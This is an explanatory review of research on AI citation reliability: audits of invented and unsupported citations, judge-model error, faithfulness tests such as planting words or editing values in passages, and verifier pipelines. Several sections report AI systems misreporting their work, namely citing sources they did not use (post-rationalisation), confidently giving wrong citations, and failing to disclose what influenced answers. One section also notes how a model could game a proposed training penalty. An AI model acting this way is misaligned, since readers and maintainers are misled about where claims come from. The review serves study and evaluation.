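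All but one of the methods used a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Access to retrieved text mattered more than the timing of the citations. On FEVER, retrieval raised correctness from 27% to 77% for the method that cites while writing.

Gao and colleagues found that ChatGPT's citation recall was 73.6% when it wrote from retrieved passages and cited them as it went, but only 26.7% when it answered from memory and software then attached the most similar passage to each sentence. The answers from memory were often correct, but no passage resembled them closely enough to make a good citation. The quality of citations added afterwards therefore depends heavily on how the system wrote the draft and how well it searches for sources. These citations also don't show whether the model used the source.

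A third method is to return the exact passage, as described in Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its developer interface. Software splits each document into sentences, and the model indicates which of them support each part of its answer. The software then returns the text of those sentences with their location, such as a page number. As with SymGen's placeholders, the model cannot misquote the source, and the reader can check a sentence or two instead of a whole page.

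This still doesn't ensure that every claim has a citation, so the documentation tells developers who extract data from documents to check that each value has one. The feature also can't cite images or scanned pages without extractable text. Even an exact quotation may not support the claim.

Anthropic (2025) said at launch that the feature improved recall by up to 15% over most systems developers had built themselves. One customer, the financial software company Endex, said source hallucinations and formatting problems had fallen from 10% to 0%. Neither figure comes from an independent test.

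Recent models are good at quoting exactly. In a test on clinical claims reported in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), Claude Opus 5 gave a verbatim quotation for 97.9% of its claims and Gemini 3.8 Flash for all of them, while the older GPT-4.1 mini did so for 34.4%. These figures show that the quotations match the source text, but not that they support the claims.

### Whether the source exists

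The simplest audits test whether a system can name a real source. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked eight AI search tools for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

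The tools often gave wrong or speculative answers instead of declining. Some made up links or cited copies of the article on other sites, and paid chatbots gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones. A licensing deal between the publisher and the AI company didn't guarantee an accurate citation. The test shows that these tools were bad at tracing a text to its origin. It did not cover the more common case, in which people ask a question and then check the answer's sources.

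*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, April 2026) tested links on a larger scale. Across ten models and agents, between 5% and 18% of cited web addresses did not work. Between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages, and the paper classed these as hallucinated. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent had the highest hallucination rate, at 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, and most of its dead links were to pages that had once existed.

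Rao and colleagues call their estimates of hallucinated links conservative, but the method can also overcount such links. A real page that went offline before the archive copied it would count as hallucinated.

Dead links are relatively easy to fix. The team gave three models a tool that tests a link and looks for an archived copy. The share of links that didn't work fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls, timeouts and sites that block automated visitors. Most of the unclassified links the team sampled were live. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

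A working link is very weak evidence that the cited source supports the claim. In the invented answer above, sentence 4 would cite the wrong source even if every link worked.

### Audits of support

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to nine public search and deep research systems. Of these, 168 were on debated subjects and 135 came from experts in various fields. Software split each answer into statements, and GPT-5 judged whether each listed source supported each statement. The audit has two main citation scores:

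citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement ÷ all citations

citation thoroughness = citations whose source supports the statement ÷ all pairs of a statement and a listed source that supports it

The invented answer would have an accuracy of 1 in 7. Its thoroughness would be 1 in 3, because three sentence-source pairs qualify (sentence 1 with A, sentence 1 with D, and sentence 4 with D) and the answer cites only the first. Sentences 2 and 3 would count as unsupported because no single source backs either.

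The abstract reports citation accuracy of 40% to 80% for deep research systems as of August 2025. GPT-5's deep research mode scored 79.1%, You.com's 72.3%, Copilot's 62.1% and Perplexity's 58.0%. Gemini's score is 50.3% in the results table but 40.3% in the text. GPT-5's ordinary search mode scored 31.4%, below that range. Thoroughness varied even more, from 9.1% for Perplexity to 87.5% for GPT-5's deep research mode.

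These numbers seem rough, because GPT-5's verdicts correlated at only 0.62 with human annotators' verdicts on a sample of 100 judgments. The Perplexity figures are also hard to reconcile, since 58% of its citations were reportedly accurate, yet 97.5% of its relevant statements had no support from any listed source. The large differences between products are probably real, but the small ones may not be.

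A more recent audit covers AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports that one in nine of their factual claims lacked support in the cited sources. A 2023 audit of commercial AI search engines by Liu and colleagues, cited in *Beyond fabrication*, found full support for only about half of the sentences. Systems have probably improved since then, but the two audits covered different products, so the difference doesn't measure the improvement. One unsupported claim in nine is still a lot for a product that answers billions of people's searches.

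### More searching and less support

In *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues had 14 models write research reports using web search. They extracted the cited claims, fetched the sources, and tested whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the claim.

For the 11 frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to relevant pages. But the share of citations that passed the fact check ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who opened a few links to see if they looked relevant would miss most of the problems.

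Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls two models could make while researching. The table shows the share of citations that passed the fact check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4 fell by 62 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 22, while at least 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages at every depth. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models get worse at matching each fact to its source as they collect more.

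The method could lower the scores in two ways. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. A four-sentence paragraph whose only citation supports just the last sentence therefore scores 25%, even if the writer meant the citation for that sentence alone. The fact check also compares each claim with one source at a time, so a sentence that needs two sources fails with both. Longer searches probably produce more of these sentences, in which case this rule would exaggerate the decline.

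A language model did the fact check. The team reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand to calibrate it, but doesn't report the rate of agreement. A fact scored zero if the source contradicted it, if the model could not find it in the source, or if the model was unsure. For the relevance test, the team cut each page to 5,000 characters, but it doesn't say whether the fact check had the same limit. If it did, any fact past that point would have counted as missing. The model could also have missed a caveat there, such as the note in the invented press release, and accepted a false comparison.

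The samples may also be small. The team describes a set of 130 questions, but every model's success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered only 30 of them. The tables don't give the number of citations used to calculate each percentage. The starting scores of 78.6% and 80.0% match 11 out of 14 and 4 out of 5, so they could be based on very few citations.

The team works at PwC, which advises companies on using AI and could gain from concern about AI's reliability. That is a reason to want a replication, but the problems with the scoring rules matter more.

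Hirsch and colleagues also found more mistakes when an agent combined sources. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sampled sentences, while an AI-Q agent that summarised all the documents from a search made mistakes in 62%. Hirsch and colleagues allowed several sources to support a sentence together, which avoids one of the main problems with the PwC study. Combining many sources therefore probably makes citations worse, but the fall from 79% to 17% is not a reliable estimate of how much.

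### How far to trust a model as judge

All these large audits of support are difficult because people can't check tens of thousands of citations by hand and models make mistakes. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark on which even a model trained for the task scored only about 80% at classifying claims as supported or unsupported. Most of its errors involved details it had missed.

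Newer judge models still miss subtle errors. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on deliberately corrupted legal citations. The models caught most of the obvious errors, but in one of the two test sets they caught only 36.5% to 60.6% of the citations that pointed to the wrong place in the right case. GPT-4o caught the most, but it also wrongly flagged 34.9% of the valid citations, compared with 4.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

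Errors like these can distort an audit considerably. Suppose 80% of a system's citations are good and the other 20% have subtle errors. A judge with GPT-4o's error rates would pass 65.1% of the good citations and 39.4% of the bad ones, and so report a support rate of

0.80 × 0.651 + 0.20 × 0.394 = 0.60

The audit would therefore score the system 20 points too low. A more lenient judge could score it too high. Auditors can correct for this by having people check a random sample and publishing both error rates, which would make their results much more useful than a single agreement figure would.

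### Newer models

Most of the models in these audits are now out of date, and tests of newer ones have mainly checked whether sources exist. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), deep research agents each made five searches for research articles published before 2005. Five of the agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, invented no citations. But even the best agent missed about half the articles on a list compiled by experts.

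Longer reasoning may also make invented references less common. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) asked the model for 20 relevant references for each of a set of scientific papers, and could verify more of the references when the model reasoned for longer. Invented sources therefore seem to be becoming less of a problem for leading models, at least in scientific literature. But a real paper may still not support the claim it is cited for, and neither of these tests measured that.

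## Whether the system used the source it cites

A citation is not faithful if the model produced the claim without the source and added the citation afterwards. This is called post-rationalisation, and it can occur even when the citation passes every test of support.

Whether the system used the source it cites matters when someone tries to correct an error. If statisticians revise the county's March rate from 4.1% to 4.4% and update its web page, a system that writes the figure from memory and cites the page afterwards will still give 4.1%. Anyone who investigates a complaint will probably start with the page or the retriever, and will find nothing to fix in either because the old figure came from the model's memory.

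### When support is enough

Many readers have no reason to care whether the system used the source it cites. If they open the source and find the claim there, they can rely on it just as much, however the system produced the sentence. A historian who remembers a date and then looks up a reference for the footnote has not misled anyone. Using the cited source also doesn't make a claim true. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) edited a set of passages to date the first iPhone to 1967, and a model used the passages, repeated the false date and cited them.

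Support is therefore enough for someone who opens a reliable source and needs the claim only once. It isn't enough for the people who maintain the service, because users will ask the same question again after the source has changed. A well-supported citation can also mislead readers about disputed questions. If one of five retrieved passages agrees with the model's memory and the other four don't, a model that cites whatever matches its memory will cite that one. A reader who checks it will find the claim well supported and won't see the other four. Wallat and colleagues add that documents in law and medicine can be so complex that even checking support is difficult.

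### Planting words in another passage

Since the answer alone doesn't reveal whether a citation is faithful, researchers change the input and see whether the citation moves. Wallat and colleagues reasoned that adding irrelevant material should not affect a faithful citation as long as the answer stays the same. Their test plants a few words from the answer in a different document. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated it with the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and one of their cases shows the steps:

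1. The model receives five passages and the question of who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answers "Heath Ledger" and cites passage 1, from an article about the actor, which says so.
2. The researchers copy four words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", and paste them at the end of passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon.
3. They give the model the same question and the same prompt again, with the altered passage.
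4. They check which passage the model now cites for the claim. The answer is the same, but the citation has moved to passage 4.

Passage 1 was still in the input and still supported the answer, while the fragment pasted into passage 4 doesn't name the role. Matching words were enough to move the citation. This doesn't prove that the answer came from memory, because the model may have read it in passage 1 both times and cited the wrong passage the second time. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more charitable reading, since the prompt told the model to use only the passages and the pasted fragment did put some of the claim's words in passage 4. They did not check by hand how often this reading fits.

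Wallat and colleagues ran the original test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. When they inserted words into a document that the model had marked as relevant but not cited, it cited that document for the same statement in 57% of cases. The rate was 55% for documents it had already cited for something else and 12% for random ones.

The paper's abstract describes this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, but that figure doesn't measure how often the model, in ordinary use, cites a source it ignored. The test was designed to provoke the error, and the percentages cover only the new answers in which the old statement reappeared, which were 63% to 70% of the total. Command R+ can also cite several documents for one statement, so it may sometimes have added the planted document without dropping the right one.

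### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

A model might cite the altered passage even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore added a control, in which the model gets the same input with those words removed:

attributable rate = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

The effect of the planting is the share of claims for which the model cites the altered passage, minus the share for which it cites that passage in the control.

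In the main version of the test, the planted words go into a retrieved passage that the model did not cite for the claim. Removing them restores the original input. Because the model always picked its most likely next token, it would then write its original answer, which did not cite the passage for this claim. The control rate is therefore zero by construction. On Natural Questions, a set of real search questions, the model cited the altered passage for 52 of 371 claims, an attributable rate of 14.0%. The rates on three other test sets were 9.1%, 14.8% and 2.9%. The lowest came from RAGTruth, the only set that used general web text instead of Wikipedia, so a rate from one kind of document is weak evidence about the rate for another.

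The control mattered most where Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. When they counted a citation of that passage anywhere in the new answer, the apparent rate was 79% to 90%. This rate was high because they had selected passages that the model already cited, which also made the control rate 100%. On Natural Questions, the model cited the passage in 58 of 69 cases with the planted words and in all 69 without them, so the attributable rate was about −16%. When they counted only citations for the claim in question, the attributable rate was 11% to 20%, though three of the four samples were too small for a reliable estimate. The 55% from Command R+ involved similar documents, but this selection effect doesn't explain it because Wallat and colleagues looked for citations of the same statement.

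### Rewarding right answers

Developers now train search agents with reinforcement learning that rewards them when their final answer matches a reference answer. An agent that learns to answer well from documents might also learn to cite them properly. Khan and Bhuyan tested this on three agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model. The table gives each agent's attributable rate as a percentage.

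| Test set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents was detectably more faithful than the original model. R-Search was worse on all four sets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth. This isn't surprising, since the rewards had no term for citations.

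The study could reliably detect only changes of about 7 percentage points or more, which is half the original model's rate of unfaithful citations on Natural Questions. For Search-R1 on that set, the 95% confidence interval ran from 6.9 points better to 4.2 points worse. Training could therefore have removed nearly half of the unfaithful citations without the study detecting it. The agents also worked from five fixed passages in an unfamiliar format and could not run their own searches. The result rules out a large improvement under those conditions, but not when the agents search normally.

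### Inside a model that cites

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find out what determines whether a model cites a document. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, each in two versions. One version came with a document stating that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and the other with a similar sentence about something else. They instructed the model to cite the document only if it used it. After "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", the model writes either an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or a full stop.

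Their method, activation patching, copies some of the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) from one run into the other and measures how far this choice shifts. Let D be the model's score for the bracket minus its score for the full stop. When the researchers copy activations from the run with the relevant document into the other run,

patching score = (D with patch − D irrelevant) / (D relevant − D irrelevant)

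Suppose D is 4 with the relevant document, −4 with the irrelevant one and −2 after the patch. The score is then 2/8, or 25%, which would mean that the copied part accounts for about a quarter of the difference.

An early layer enriched the network's representation of the name "Uganda" in the document, and the model then matched it to the same name in the question. The question was worded identically in both runs, yet copying the activations at "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation behaviour. The signal then passed through many components in the middle layers. Corrupting one attention head there removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but restoring a single head typically brought back only 10% to 30%.

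Van Dort and Heuss found that the activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive for the citation. If the model had cited the document because it took the answer from there, those activations should have strongly influenced the citation. They conclude that the model may decide whether to cite by a shortcut that runs alongside the process that produces the answer.

This account of how post-rationalisation could happen is plausible, but the evidence for separate processes is incomplete. The study also found effects at the answer in the later layers, where signals from earlier parts of the text come together. It did not trace how the model finds the answer, so it can't show how much the two processes overlap. The experiment made the shortcut unusually effective because the irrelevant documents were about other subjects. A document that discussed Uganda without naming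 its capital would have been a harder test.

The components do control whether a citation appears. Multiplying their output by 1.2 restored more than 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly left out, with almost no effect on whether its answers were right. An engineer could therefore make a model cite more often without making it rely more on documents.

### Removing a source and changing it

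Another way to measure a source's influence is to take it away. *ContextCite* does this for every sentence in the input. It deletes random sets of sentences and records the probability p that the model assigns to its original statement each time. It then fits an equation to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weight wᵢ measures that sentence's influence. Usually only a few sentences matter, so the fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero. In one example, 32 rounds of deletion were enough for an input of 98 sentences.

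Deleting several sentences at once helps when two sources give the same fact. Suppose a county table and a news story both give the rate of 4.1%. The model writes "4.1%" with a probability of 0.95 if it has both, 0.94 if it has either one, and 0.10 if it has neither. Removing only the table lowers the log-odds of "4.1%" by about 0.2, which makes the table look irrelevant. A linear fit to the log-odds for all four combinations gives each source a weight of about 2.6. If the model also remembered the figure and wrote it with a probability of 0.90 without any source, each weight would fall to about 0.4.

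A low weight shows that the model could have written the claim without the source, but not that it would have ignored the source if the figure there had been different. Somebody correcting an error needs to know whether it would. Abbas and colleagues tested this by choosing a date or number that appeared in both the passages and the model's answer, replacing it throughout the passages with a false value, and asking the question again. They classed the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the new value, and from memory if it repeated the old one.

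Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from memory. For example, after the researchers changed the date of *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952 in the passages, a model still gave 1977 and cited three of those passages. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters attached citations to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

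These rates depend on how believable the false value is, since it is reasonable for a model to reject an impossible date. Moving dates by two to five years gave rates of 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B, while moving them by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3% and 17.6%. The smaller changes are a better guide to what happens when someone revises a statistic. An earlier version of the test also left the true value visible in passage titles, and fixing this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

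A model may follow a source even when it already knows the fact. Qwen2.5-7B followed the edited passages for 191 of the 220 claims it could have made without any passages. This helps explain why *ContextCite* scores were no better than chance at identifying the claims this model could have made from memory. The method measures how much a source contributes to a claim, and was not designed to test whether the model would follow a correction.

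Programs that check whether a source supports a claim did no better. After the edit, none of the passages that Qwen2.5-7B cited for its claims from memory contained the value it gave. A good checker should have rejected those citations, so the test mainly shows that the checkers were weak. Abbas and colleagues argue that such programs can't detect post-rationalisation because the model chooses a source that agrees with what it has written. Their argument holds for ordinary sources but can't explain this result.

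### Training models to cite what they used

If correct answers don't come with faithful citations, developers can reward citations separately. They usually reward citations that support the claim. In *DR Tulu* (2025), for example, a language model scores a claim 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on whether the cited snippets support it fully, partly or not at all. A post-rationalised citation can still score 1 under this system.

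Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, instead based the reward on removal. A good citation should be necessary, so the statement becomes less likely without the cited sentences, and sufficient, so the statement stays likely when the model has only those sentences. Adding the two measures gives

reward = log p(statement | only the cited sentences) − log p(statement | everything except them)

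If the first probability is 0.8 and the second is 0.2, the reward is 1.39. If the model remembers the fact and the second probability is 0.75, the reward is only 0.06. But leaving the citation out would usually score below zero, because the model then has no cited sentences in the first term and the full text in the second. Even a nearly useless citation therefore scores higher than none, which is the wrong result when the claim comes from memory.

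The researchers used this reward to choose the best of up to ten candidate citations, then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on those choices. Together, the two steps raised the model's average citation score from 73.8 to 79.1. GPT-4o calculated that score by judging whether the cited sentences supported the claims. The reward therefore helps a model find supporting sentences, but whether it also makes citations more faithful remains to be tested.

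A third method teaches the model to name what influenced its answer, or to state that nothing did. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave models a question with a piece of information that pointed to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage. If a model gave that answer, they asked the question four more times without the information. They counted the information as influential if the model repeated the answer at most once, and as not influential if it repeated the answer at least three times. They then rewrote only the final line of the model's original response to name the source or say "none", and trained the model on the result.

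The main score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential information that the model credits and the share of other information that it correctly leaves out. Guessing scores 50%. For user suggestions, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 49% to 86%. For passages written to argue for false answers, taken from a separate benchmark, the score rose from 66% to between 77% and 84% across three training runs.

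Training has to cover the kinds of source that the system will use. A version of the model trained only on user suggestions got worse at crediting tools, falling from 72% to 53%. Even after the broader training, about one response in six was wrong. In most of a sample of 50 omissions, the model presented an answer as its own knowledge when the answer had depended on the supplied information. Even so, this is the most promising of the three methods for assigning responsibility, because it lets the model report that a claim did not depend on the source.

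Khan and Bhuyan propose using their planting test in training and penalizing the model whenever its citation follows the planted words. That would discourage crude word matching, but a model could avoid the penalty by learning to ignore pasted fragments and still answer from memory.

### From small models to frontier systems

These studies tested the faithfulness of document citations only in Command R+ and in models with at most 14 billion parameters. Small open models let researchers read probabilities and activations that companies usually keep private. Experiments on them can show that a failure is possible, how it might arise, and whether a test has a flaw such as the missing control, but they can't establish how often a leading commercial system cites a source it did not use.

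It is also unsafe to extrapolate from a model's size. Within the Qwen2.5 family, Abbas and colleagues found that the share of claims drawn from memory rose from 1.2% at half a billion parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion. But Llama-3.1-8B had a higher rate than the largest Qwen model, so training matters too. About a quarter of the largest Qwen model's answers gave the planted value but added that the source seemed wrong, which the smaller models' answers almost never did. For instance, one answer repeated a false date of 2029 for the last season of *Jersey Shore* and warned that it could be an error. A frontier model may remember more than a small one and also be better at telling the reader when the source conflicts with its memory.

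The most direct evidence on frontier models concerns suggestions from users. Zhou and colleagues tested whether eleven such models could report when a suggestion had changed their answer, and found balanced accuracy between 50% and 66%. When a suggestion had changed the answer, nine of the models acknowledged it in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 55%, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. These models were poor at reporting what had influenced them, though they may do better with documents, which they have more practice citing.

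Both tests, planting words and changing values, require only control over the documents, so researchers could run them on commercial models that accept supplied text. A company can test its own service the same way by changing the county's rate in a test copy of the page and asking the question again. If the answer still contains the old figure, revising the real page won't correct it, and the company would do better to have software insert the value from a database.

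## Verifiers that check claims before they reach the reader

A verifier checks the claims in a draft before the user sees it, and the system then keeps, changes or removes each one. This can correct the answer a user is about to read, whereas changing a test page can only show a company that its service would ignore a correction. Whether a verifier is worth using depends on how many false claims it catches, how many true ones it wrongly rejects, and how often it repeats the mistakes of the model that wrote the draft.

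### From a draft to a list of claims

Most verifiers follow much the same steps. For the invented answer about unemployment, they would go like this:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims: unemployment in the county was 4.1% in March, this was below the state average, and this is a good time to look for work.
2. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by filling in the county's name and the year.
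3. Software looks for evidence in a database, in supplied documents or on the web.
4. A model or a rule labels each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking enough evidence.
5. The system keeps the supported claims and rewrites, deletes or flags the others.

Rewriting a claim to stand alone can change it, so the rewritten claim needs its own check. If the model fills in the wrong year, for example, the verifier checks a claim that the answer never made. Deleting a claim can also affect the rest of the answer. Without the comparison, the invented answer reads "Unemployment in the county was 4.1% in March, so this is a good time to look for work", and the advice has even less support than before.

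Researchers first built this pipeline to grade models. In 2023 Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which splits a biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and counts how many Wikipedia supports:

FActScore = supported facts ÷ all facts in the answer

Human annotators scored ChatGPT's biographies at 58% by this measure. An automated version, which retrieved Wikipedia passages and used a model to check each fact, came within about two points of the human averages. That is close enough to rank models, but it is weaker evidence that the method can filter answers. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average, but a filter acts on each verdict separately.

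FActScore also favours short answers that stick to safe facts. SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, corrects for this by setting a number K of facts that a good answer should contain. Its score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's facts that are supported) and recall (the number of supported facts divided by K, capped at 1). If K is 20, an answer with ten supported facts and no errors has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%, which gives a score of 67%.

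SAFE added a step that makes each fact understandable on its own, and it searched Google instead of only Wikipedia. It agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts. When the researchers rechecked 100 of the disagreements, they sided with SAFE in 76. The human labels were therefore an imperfect standard, which is a problem for most tests of verifiers.

### True parts and a misleading whole

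Splitting an answer discards whatever the claims convey together. Suppose another invented answer reads:

> The county's unemployment rate fell from 4.6% to 4.1% between January and March. A warehouse with 200 jobs opened there in February.

Both sentences are true. But suppose the rate fell because several hundred people gave up looking for work and so no longer counted as unemployed. A reader will probably conclude that hiring brought the rate down, and the verifier can't reject that conclusion because the answer never states it.

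Shared names cause a similar problem. In 2024 Cheng-Han Chiang and Hung-yi Lee pointed out that a biography can combine facts about several people with the same name. A checker that looks up each fact separately can find support for all of them and give the biography a high score.

A verifier that reads the whole answer can avoid some of these errors. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents four benchmarks, mostly from Google, for answers from memory, from web search, about images and about a supplied document. In the document test, called FACTS Grounding, a judge model reads the full response and passes it only if the document supports every claim that needs support. This rule is strict enough that a response with 20 claims, each independently 99% likely to be grounded, would pass only 82% of the time. A single verdict also doesn't show which claim failed, so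 to repair the answer, a system still has to split it into claims.

After checking the separate claims, the system could have a model write down what an ordinary reader would conclude from the whole answer, then check those conclusions as well. This takes more computation, and it works only if the model can predict what readers will infer.

Strict checking also rewards vagueness. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a request to summarise the advantages and disadvantages of wind energy from a detailed report. A reply that wind energy is clean and renewable but has some challenges is fully grounded but nearly useless, and the benchmark's judges disqualify such replies. A verifier that deletes every doubtful claim also makes answers vaguer, so a service that uses one should measure how much of the question its answers still cover.

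### How often judge models are right

Cheng and colleagues chose their judges by comparing several models with human ratings of 320 responses. The precision and recall they report imply that 252 of the responses were grounded and 68 were not. We can use those counts to calculate how each judge would perform as a filter. The first row shows a filter that passes every response.

| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught | Grounded responses wrongly rejected | Verdicts that were right | Ungrounded share of what passes |
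|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 79% | 21% |
| GPT-5, old instructions | 28% | 7% | 79% | 17% |
| GPT-5, revised instructions | 68% | 27% | 72% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, revised instructions | 49% | 17% | 76% | 14% |

Accuracy is a poor measure of these judges. GPT-5 with the revised instructions was right less often than a filter that passes everything, yet it roughly halved the ungrounded share. Cheng and colleagues sensibly ranked the judges by a score that gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded responses, and chose the last two in the table. The large change between the two GPT-5 rows is worrying because the instructions were revised only slightly. But with only 68 ungrounded responses, each catch rate could be off by about ten points, and both models are now old.

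These error rates also affect the leaderboard, whose grounding score starts from the average of the two judges' pass rates. If the rates in the table held for every model, a model whose responses were all grounded would score about 78%. The best score in the paper is 74.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the gap between that score and 100% may therefore be due to judge error, though the judges' error rates probably differ between models.

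A model judges claims more accurately with evidence than from memory. In the FACTS paper's test of memory, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 76.4% of the questions correctly. By March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 78.9%, according to *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026). These questions are unusually hard, since the benchmark kept only those that five open models had all got wrong, but claims that need a verifier are often about obscure facts too. *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization* (Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness, 2026) tested two small OpenAI models on 300 claims, first with the claim alone and then with the relevant part of a knowledge graph. With the added evidence, accuracy rose from 72% to 84% for GPT-4o mini and from 75% to 84% for GPT-4.1 mini.

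### What a verifier buys

Let f be the share of claims in the draft that are false. Suppose the verifier catches a share r of the false claims and wrongly rejects a share a of the true ones, and the system deletes whatever it rejects. The claims that remain are the false ones it missed, f(1 − r), and the true ones it accepted, (1 − f)(1 − a). The share of remaining claims that are false is therefore

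f(1 − r) / [f(1 − r) + (1 − f)(1 − a)]

If 100 of 1,000 claims are false, a verifier that rejects 80% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones removes 80 false claims and 45 true ones. Of the 875 claims left, 20 are false, so the false share falls from 10% to about 2.3%.

The 45 lost true claims are part of the price. If a false claim does L times as much harm as a true one does good, deleting the rejected claims is worthwhile when f · r · L is greater than (1 − f) · a, or

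L > (1 − f)a / (f · r)

In this example L has to exceed only 0.56, which nearly any service would meet. But if a better writer gets only 1% of its claims wrong, the same verifier removes 8 false claims and about 50 true ones per thousand, and L has to exceed 6.2. As writers improve, a verifier has to reject fewer true claims to remain worth using. Flagging doubtful claims instead of deleting them reduces the harm from rejecting true ones, provided readers take notice of the flags.

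### When the verifier makes the writer's mistake

The catch rate in the formula has to be the rate for errors this particular writer makes. A test that uses errors from other sources, such as sentences that researchers have altered, may give a much higher catch rate. If the verifier has learned the same falsehood as the writer, it will pass the claim however thorough its check is.

Suppose the verifier shares the writer's error on some of the false claims and misses all of those, but still catches 80% of the rest. With the other figures unchanged, the results are:

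| Errors shared with the writer | False claims caught | False share left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 2.3% |
| A quarter | 60% | 4.5% |
| Half | 40% | 6.6% |
| All | 0% | 10.5% |

In the last row the verifier makes things slightly worse than having none, because it removes true claims and no false ones.

Models do share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. Replacing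 a weak verifier with a strong one from a rival developer therefore adds less independence than it might seem to.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, since it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models.

The 60% figure covers only the questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the share of a writer's errors that a verifier will pass. If a verifier is wrong on half of the questions that the writer gets wrong, and gives the same answer in 60% of those cases, it shares 30% of the writer's errors. In the example above, that would leave about 4.9% of claims false. Multiple-choice tests may also exaggerate the overlap by offering every model the same few plausible wrong answers. Recognising that a given answer is wrong is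 also easier than choosing one, especially with a source at hand.

Polling more models helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority of them would be right 99.6% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time in a test on Colombian law, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select that answer. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

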